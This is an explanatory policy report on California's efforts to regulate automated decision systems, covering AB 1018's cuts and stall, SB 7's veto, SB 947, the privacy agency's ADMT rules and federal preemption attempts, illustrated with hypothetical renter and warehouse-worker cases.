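More than 70 organisations opposed AB 1018 in 2025. The California Chamber of Commerce led the largest coalition, but the opponents also included the University of California, Los Angeles County and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts. The bill would also have covered public bodies as deployers of automated systems.

Their biggest complaint was cost. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) reports estimates that could reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year each for local agencies, state agencies and the courts. The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million initially and about $24 million a year afterwards.

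These figures are shaky. The one for state agencies still included the cost of letting people opt out of automated decisions, a right that Bauer-Kahan had dropped in July. The State Water Board expected to spend millions because it thought Excel workbooks might count as automated decision systems. The state's technology department had concluded in May that no state agency used a high-risk automated system, according to a CalMatters article that LAist republished as *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*. That is also hard to believe, because the prisons department told the legislature that it used no automated decision systems, then listed several tools that assess prisoners' risks and needs.

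The Judicial Council worried that California courts could lose some of the tools they use to assess defendants before trial. Universities, nonprofits and the state of Virginia developed these tools and earn little or nothing from them, so they might withdraw the tools rather than pay for assessments and audits.

Businesses also feared the penalties. The Chamber's coalition said it was unclear what counted as one violation and objected to fines where nobody had been harmed. If every applicant counted separately, a landlord who forgot to notify 40 people could face a penalty of up to $1 million. A court would be unlikely to impose that much, and the September amendments listed circumstances for judges to consider, but lawyers would still have to warn small landlords of the risk.

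Lenders complained of overlap with federal law, which already makes them explain why they refused credit and gives borrowers a way to dispute errors. They also said that appeals would require a kind of manual underwriting that the mortgage industry had not regularly used for nearly three decades. Bauer-Kahan exempted developers covered by federal financial privacy law from the developer duties, but lenders kept their duties as deployers.

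The Chamber's coalition also argued that people can be as biased as software and are harder to inspect, so a heavy burden on software might push employers and landlords back to worse decisions made by people. This is a good argument against banning automated decisions but a weaker one against testing them, because without tests nobody knows whether the software is fairer than the person it replaces.

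In their joint letter, TechEquity Action, SEIU California and their allies relied on evidence of past harm, some of which they described imprecisely. They wrote that lending models were twice as likely to deny Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances, citing an investigation by The Markup. The Assembly privacy committee gives that investigation's figure as 80% more likely, and the finding was about lenders' decisions, in which software was only one factor.

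Their health care example was better. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that picked out patients at high risk of getting sicker. It predicted future spending, assuming that sicker patients cost more. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, the software rated them as lower risk than equally sick white patients. A developer who compared the scores with patients' health would have found the problem before selling the product, and AB 1018 was meant to bring about that kind of check.

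The Assembly privacy committee answered several of the Chamber's points in its analysis, though Bauer-Kahan chairs that committee. It rejected an exemption for firms with 100 employees or fewer because a tiny start-up can make a widely used system. It preferred independent audits to companies auditing themselves. But it accepted that appeals raised difficulties, since an employer often can't give someone a job that another person already has.

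### Held over

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced on 12 September 2025, in the last hours of that year's session, that AB 1018 would become a two-year bill. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update*, she said the pause would allow more talks with opponents and with Governor Gavin Newsom's office. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity told CalMatters that more lobbyists had tried to kill AB 1018 that week than any other AI bill she had seen. She thought the bill could have passed, but said its backers had paused it to work with the governor.

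Nobody can check her count because there was no vote, but her explanation makes tactical sense. A veto would almost certainly have ended the bill, while a pause kept it alive for another year with its committee approvals intact.

### The text of August 2026

AB 1018 stayed in the inactive file for 11 months. It came back on 21 August 2026 with major cuts, and Bauer-Kahan amended it again on 28 August. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) reproduces the later text, but the summary at the top of that page still describes the old version.

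| | 3 July 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's impact assessment | Before release, then yearly | Before release, then yearly | None |
| Independent audits | Developers, and deployers whose decisions affect more than 6,000 people in three years | Developers only, from 2030 | None |
| Right to opt out | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |
| Notice before a decision | Detailed and personal | General notice allowed | General notice allowed, details on request |
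| Notice after a decision | To everyone, within 5 days | To everyone, within 5 days | Only after an adverse outcome, within 30 days |

An adverse outcome is a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service. Prices or terms materially worse than those similar people get also count if they are likely to limit, delay or effectively deny that access.

Developers now had to give deployers little more than instructions, an explanation of how the system could be adjusted and any technical information needed to comply. The list of consequential decisions had shrunk from 16 categories in July 2025 to seven. It no longer included criminal justice, whose inclusion had worried the courts. The definition of an automated decision system now excluded spreadsheets, which should have addressed the Water Board's concern.

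### One renter under both versions

Suppose Ana applies for a $2,000 flat. The landlord uses software that scores applicants from 0 to 100, and he refuses anyone below 60. The software gives Ana 48 because it has matched her with an eviction case against another woman of the same name, and the landlord turns her down on 1 March.

Under the September 2025 version, the screening company would already have tested whether the software was accurate and whether it affected protected groups differently, and the landlord would have told applicants, at least in a general notice, that he used it. By 6 March he would have to write to Ana explaining what part the score played in the refusal, what personal information went into it and where that information came from. She could correct the eviction record and appeal the refusal. The July draft gave her 30 business days to do so.

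Under the August 2026 version, nobody would have had to test the software. The landlord could announce on his website or in an automatic reply that he used it. He would have until 31 March to tell Ana what part the score had played in the refusal. The same letter would explain how to ask which of her characteristics the software had assessed, where her data came from and which factors had counted most. If she asked, she would have a good chance of discovering the false eviction record. She could still appeal. A right to correct the record also remained after the cuts of 21 August, according to the Orange County Business Council's notice *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026).

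The extra 25 days matter a great deal to Ana because a landlord with other applicants will probably have let the flat by the end of March, so an appeal would mostly help her with her next application. She already has some rights under federal credit-reporting law. A landlord who refuses someone because of a screening report has to name the company that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. AB 1018 would have added an explanation of the score and an appeal to the landlord.

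Limiting letters to adverse outcomes would barely reduce the number Ana's landlord sends. If 40 people apply for one flat, he refuses 39 of them and still has to send 39 letters. A lender that approves 90 of every 100 applicants would send ten letters instead of 100.

Removing impact assessments is the larger loss, even though Ana would never have read one. She can find out that her own record is wrong, but she can't tell from one refusal whether the software rejects Black applicants or single mothers more often than others. The attorney general could have asked for the developer's figures under the 2025 version, but the developer might not have any under the 2026 version.

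### What the concessions bought

The July 2025 concessions may have reassured some senators, since the accompanying committee vote was 11-2 with every Democrat voting yes, but they didn't win over the opposition. Every opponent listed in July in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) was still on the Senate's list in September, and Los Angeles County and the Judicial Council had joined them. Some groups may not have updated their positions, though they had almost two months to do so.

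In early September Bauer-Kahan exempted generative AI, which produces text and images, from the bill. The exemption could have spared the largest AI companies, but TechNet, whose members include Google and OpenAI, still ran video advertisements against the bill, and the pause came a week later.

The August 2026 cuts to the bill were the deepest and got the most favorable response. The Orange County Business Council called them "meaningful improvements" but said it would still oppose the bill because of compliance costs, the risk of lawsuits and the prospect of different rules in every state. The council was only one of the opponents, and others may have softened their positions in private.

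When the bill paused in 2025, Gordon said it would require companies to test their tools for bias and to inform people when AI helped make a critical decision. Less than a year later, the bill no longer required testing. This was a major loss for TechEquity, because the central demand of its second AI principle is that companies show a tool is safe before they use it on people. The remaining duty to inform people was still useful. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who audits algorithms, told CalMatters that people can't contest a decision if they don't know software was involved, though she doubted that the state had enough staff to enforce the bill.

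Even the reduced bill did not get a vote. California requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a house passes it, so the amendments of 28 August delayed any vote until 31 August, the last day of the session. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*, which tracks the bill, lists the last action as 30 August, when the Senate ordered it to third reading, the stage at which senators can vote on it. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026), the official record of action on Assembly bills from 31 August to 1 September, has no entry for AB 1018.

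On that last day the Senate gave final approval, by 28 votes to 10, to SB 947, a bill to regulate automated decisions in employment only, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026). The official records contain no explanation of why AB 1018 was left out, and no public explanation from TechEquity or announcement of a replacement for 2027 has surfaced. Another attempt would need a new bill, and a new governor would decide whether to sign it.

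## Workplace AI laws, privacy rules and federal preemption

SB 947, the employment bill that the Senate passed on the day AB 1018 ran out of time, was a second attempt by Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator from Pleasanton. The legislature had passed his similar bill, SB 7, a year earlier. He called both bills the No Robo Bosses Act. Unions sponsored them and TechEquity supported them.

### SB 7 and the veto

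The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored SB 7, according to *SB 7* (2025), an analysis of the July text by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. TechEquity Action sent a letter of support that drew on TechEquity's interviews with contract workers. Some had lost pay or faced unsustainable quotas because software assessed their work.

Under the July 2025 text, an employer that used an automated decision system had these main duties:

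- It had to tell workers at least 30 days before it began using the system for decisions about such things as pay, schedules or tasks. Job applicants had to hear about any system used in hiring.
- It could not rely primarily on the system to discipline or dismiss anyone. A person had to investigate first.
- It had to let workers see and correct their data. Someone who was disciplined or dismissed could appeal within 30 days, and a dismissed worker who won the appeal got the job back.

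The bill also banned software that predicted workers' behaviour, and systems that judged them mainly on customer ratings. Each violation carried a $500 penalty.

The bill passed the Assembly 45 to 17 and the Senate 28 to 9 in September 2025, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *CA Legislature OK's McNerney's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. By then the bill no longer let workers sue under it themselves, but it still required advance notices, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers.

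Governor Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. He agreed that these systems could harm workers, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that covered "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the limit on customer ratings would stop employers from rewarding good staff. His objection to the notices was partly reasonable, since ordinary scheduling software could have required one. The sponsors had argued that a single notice for each new system was a small burden.

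### What changed in SB 947

McNerney's 2026 bill left out the advance notices and the limit on customer ratings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) called the bill significantly narrower than SB 7. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that the new bill undid many amendments they had won in 2025. Both were partly right, because the bill dropped some duties but gave workers who asked for their data the right to more detail.

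The legislature then cut the bill further. Digital Democracy's *SB 947* (2026) tracks the changes between versions, and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the law Newsom signed on 30 September 2026.

| | SB 7, July 2025 | SB 947, June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before a system is used | Yes | No | No |
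| Human check before dismissal | Investigation | Independent investigation | Corroboration, which may use the system's own data |
| Worker's own data | Access and correction | Copy of the last 12 months | Description on request |
| Appeal | Yes | No | No |
| Predicting behaviour | Banned | Banned for employment decisions | Banned only as part of punishing workers for using their legal rights |
| Lawsuits by workers | Yes | No | No |

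TechEquity Action signed the union coalition's letter for SB 947, and TechEquity testified at hearings in April and June 2026, according to CalMatters' lobbying database. There is no sign that it drafted the bill or led the campaign.

Dropping independent contractors from the law's coverage weakened part of TechEquity's case. Many of the data workers it had surveyed are self-employed, and the law won't help them unless they can show they are really employees. The law does cover people on a staffing firm's payroll, because its definition of an employer includes labour contractors.

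### A dismissal under SB 947

Suppose Marcus packs orders in a warehouse. In September 2027, two months after the law starts to apply, productivity software scores him 52 out of 100. The cut-off is 60, so the software flags him for dismissal. His score fell because his scanner was broken for three shifts.

If the warehouse fires everyone the software flags without anyone reviewing the cases, it breaks the law by relying solely on the score. Forty such dismissals would cost it $20,000 in civil penalties if each counted as one violation. Public lawyers could also seek punitive damages and legal fees. Marcus wouldn't automatically get his job back, though the Labor Commissioner could order temporary relief during an investigation.

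If a manager bases the decision primarily on the score, someone has to corroborate the score first, using the scan records behind it or other evidence, such as evaluations, Marcus's work or witness interviews. A reviewer who learns about the scanner should conclude that the score is misleading, and the warehouse then can't use it to dismiss Marcus. But a reviewer who looks only at the scan records may just confirm that Marcus scanned too few parcels. The independent investigation in the June version would have been more likely to uncover the reason.

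If the warehouse goes ahead, it must tell Marcus in a separate written notice that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result. It must also tell him in the notice whom to contact and that it may not retaliate against him for using his rights. He can ask for a description of his data, but he has no right to correct the data or to appeal.

Now suppose Marcus already has two written warnings for lateness and his supervisor treats the score as a minor extra reason. The warehouse then doesn't have to corroborate the score or send the notice. The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers have an incentive to describe their use of software as minor.

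The law partly offsets this by putting the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone shows that software played a part, the warehouse must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the score or that it followed the rules. That would help Marcus if his case got that far, but he would first have to suspect that software was involved. The warehouse has to tell him only if it accepts that it relied primarily on the score.

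### The employers' case and the unions' answer

Employers argued that human checks would slow them down when software had already found an obvious problem, such as a worker without protective equipment. The unions replied that losing a job was serious enough to justify a human looking at the evidence. The signed law mostly resolves this dispute, since a manager could corroborate an alert by watching the footage.

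Employers and unions disagreed more fundamentally about prediction. Employers said that banks needed software to assess the risk of fraud by staff. The unions called such predictions pseudo-scientific and said that software from one company, Teramind, could flag workers as likely thieves because of their debts or spending. Employers largely won this argument, although a bank that wanted to fire someone primarily because of such a prediction would still have to corroborate it.

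Small businesses objected to SB 7's appeals because a restaurant with one manager has nobody else to hear an appeal and would have to pay an outsider. The unions thought a second reviewer was essential because the first might just look for evidence that the software was right. SB 947 has no second reviewer, so the quality of the first check matters more.

The Chamber opposed SB 947 until the end, saying it had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The complaint about standards is fair, given how much depends on the word "primarily". The Chamber also warned that the cost would discourage employers from using software that could reduce bias. That seems less likely under the signed law, which lets employers use software for most purposes without telling anyone.

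The coalition that included TechEquity Action cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a careers website, to show that the problem was common. The survey found that 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. That figure covers several kinds of decisions, so it doesn't show how often software alone fires people.

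### The union package of 2026

SB 947 was one of nine AI bills that unions pressed Newsom to sign. Johnson (2026) reported in the CalMatters article *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that he signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. Union leaders had warned him that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. The warning may have influenced him, and so may the cuts to SB 947, several of which addressed his reasons for vetoing SB 7.

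The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) published a longer list of signed bills, including some outside the group of nine. SB 951 requires employers to give more information about layoffs caused by AI. AB 1609 requires businesses to connect customers to a human representative within 15 minutes of a request, and AB 1979 leaves clinical decisions to licensed health professionals. TechEquity testified at hearings on all three.

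Two more of the signed bills dealt with workplace surveillance. TechEquity supported Assemblymember Sade Elhawary's AB 1331, and a lobbyist testified for the group at a Judiciary Committee hearing in July 2025. The group also testified on Assemblymember Isaac Bryan's AB 1883 at several hearings in 2026. The Labor Federation and the Teamsters co-sponsored both bills, and Newsom signed them on 30 September.

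AB 1331 ended up as a modest law. According to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), it bans employers from using surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms.

AB 1883 restricts particular kinds of surveillance wherever they happen. It stops employers from using AI tools to recognise or predict workers' emotions or to collect neural data (recordings of nervous system activity). A call centre could still record how long an agent spends on the phone but couldn't use software to judge whether she sounded angry. The May version, described in the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), also barred drawing conclusions about people from the way they walk.

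The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) described AB 1883 as a severe restraint on safety and management tools. That seems exaggerated, because the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) told employers that they could still use surveillance for safety or other purposes if they avoided the prohibited methods. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a penalty of up to $500 per violation.

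### The privacy agency's rules

TechEquity also tried to get protections without a new statute. In 2020, California voters passed Proposition 24, which created a state privacy agency and required it to write rules on what the agency calls automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The rules apply to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives both workers and customers rights over their data.

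In early 2024 TechEquity joined unions and researchers in asking the California Privacy Protection Agency to give workers the same protections as consumers. A worker who disliked being monitored could do little at the time except find another job, according to TechEquity's *To the California Privacy Protection Agency* (2024).

A year later TechEquity (2025), writing as TechEquity Action with the People's Tech Project, asked the agency to strengthen its draft. The two groups wanted a broader definition of ADMT, clearer notices and a meaningful right to opt out. They also wanted more thorough risk assessments, with a role for affected communities, and more power for the agency to act on the results.

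The letter overstated TechEquity's own research. It said only 3% of California renters knew about the "AI companies" deciding their access to housing, but the survey found only that 3% could name a screening company.

Businesses wanted much less regulation. An April 2025 open letter from TechEquity, unions and privacy groups said that business representatives had attacked the ADMT rules at the agency's hearings and that 18 state legislators had told the agency to redraft all its regulations. In January the agency had also lost Vinhcent Le, a board member who favoured strong protections.

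The agency narrowed its draft in May. About 40 organisations, including TechEquity Action, listed the losses in a letter that EPIC (2025) published:

- The rules would apply only to technology that replaced or substantially replaced human decisions. An employer could use a score to help choose whom to fire and remain outside them.
- Businesses no longer had to tell people that ADMT had contributed to a decision against them. A fired worker who asked about the decision wouldn't necessarily get to see the score.
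- Employers could refuse opt-outs from systems that assigned work or set pay without first testing those systems for accuracy and discrimination.
- Risk assessments no longer had to record whether a business had checked that its system worked. The draft also dropped a ban on using personal data in ADMT when the privacy risks outweighed the benefits.

The agency's staff estimated that the narrowed ADMT rules would apply to only 10% of the businesses covered by the privacy law. The coalition said the agency had adopted none of the recommendations in its January letter.

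Critics of the earlier drafts welcomed the changes. TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that had asked for a narrower definition, commended the agency. In its *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025), the Entertainment Software Association, the video game industry's trade group, praised "significant improvements." Business lobbying probably worked, although the agency may also have worried about costs or lawsuits.

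The final rules kept the narrower definition. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions. Those duties include telling people in advance, explaining the technology on request and, with exceptions, letting people opt out. The coalition had feared that minimal human involvement would exempt an employer. The final text is somewhat stricter. For an employer to be exempt, the person involved has to understand the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

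SB 947 leaves these rules in place for employers that the privacy law covers. Separate civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, forbid employment discrimination through automated systems (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

The privacy agency has since considered further rules on employee data. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, asked the agency not to issue them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Tech Firms Oppose California Employee Data Privacy Rules*.

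### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could undo much of this work through federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's main budget bill. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the measure would have barred states from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. AB 1018 and SB 7 both regulated automated decision systems by name, so the measure would have blocked their enforcement even if Newsom had signed them.

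In NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), civil rights and consumer groups called the proposal sweeping. Some Republicans objected too. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* credits Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, with leading the effort to defeat it. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1.

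That November, House Republicans considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly backed the idea (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). The Institute for Law & AI thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed, and the bill passed without preemption. In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade judges or Congress to override it.

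In January 2026, supporters of preemption asked Congress for something more limited. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) called on Congress to preempt certain state laws temporarily while it worked on a national framework. The signatories argued that Congress had often set a single standard for important industries. TECNA, which represents regional technology councils, had defended the original moratorium on similar grounds, saying that conflicting state rules would hurt start-ups and small businesses most.

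This argument is strongest for companies that develop AI models, since they sell the same product in every state and could struggle to build 50 versions. It's weaker when applied to a law like SB 947, because employers already deal with different minimum wages and dismissal rules in each state, and a warehouse in California can add a human check without changing how one in Nevada operates.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a middle position. It noted that the 2025 moratorium would have blocked most state laws without setting federal rules to replace them. It thought universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now and suggested that Congress start with narrower matters such as national security. States could then keep regulating dismissals and tenant screening while the federal government dealt with the risks of the most powerful models.

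TechEquity has no known statement on the moratorium, but it has a clear interest in the outcome because most of the bills it supports are state bills. It doesn't oppose federal regulation in itself. In earlier posts on its website, it appealed to Senator Chuck Schumer to protect workers in any federal AI law and praised President Biden's executive order on AI.

In September 2026 the Trump administration was promoting industry self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that on 29 September, the day before Newsom signed SB 947, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had all made a "morally binding" agreement on safety. TechEquity's own voluntary codes had changed little.
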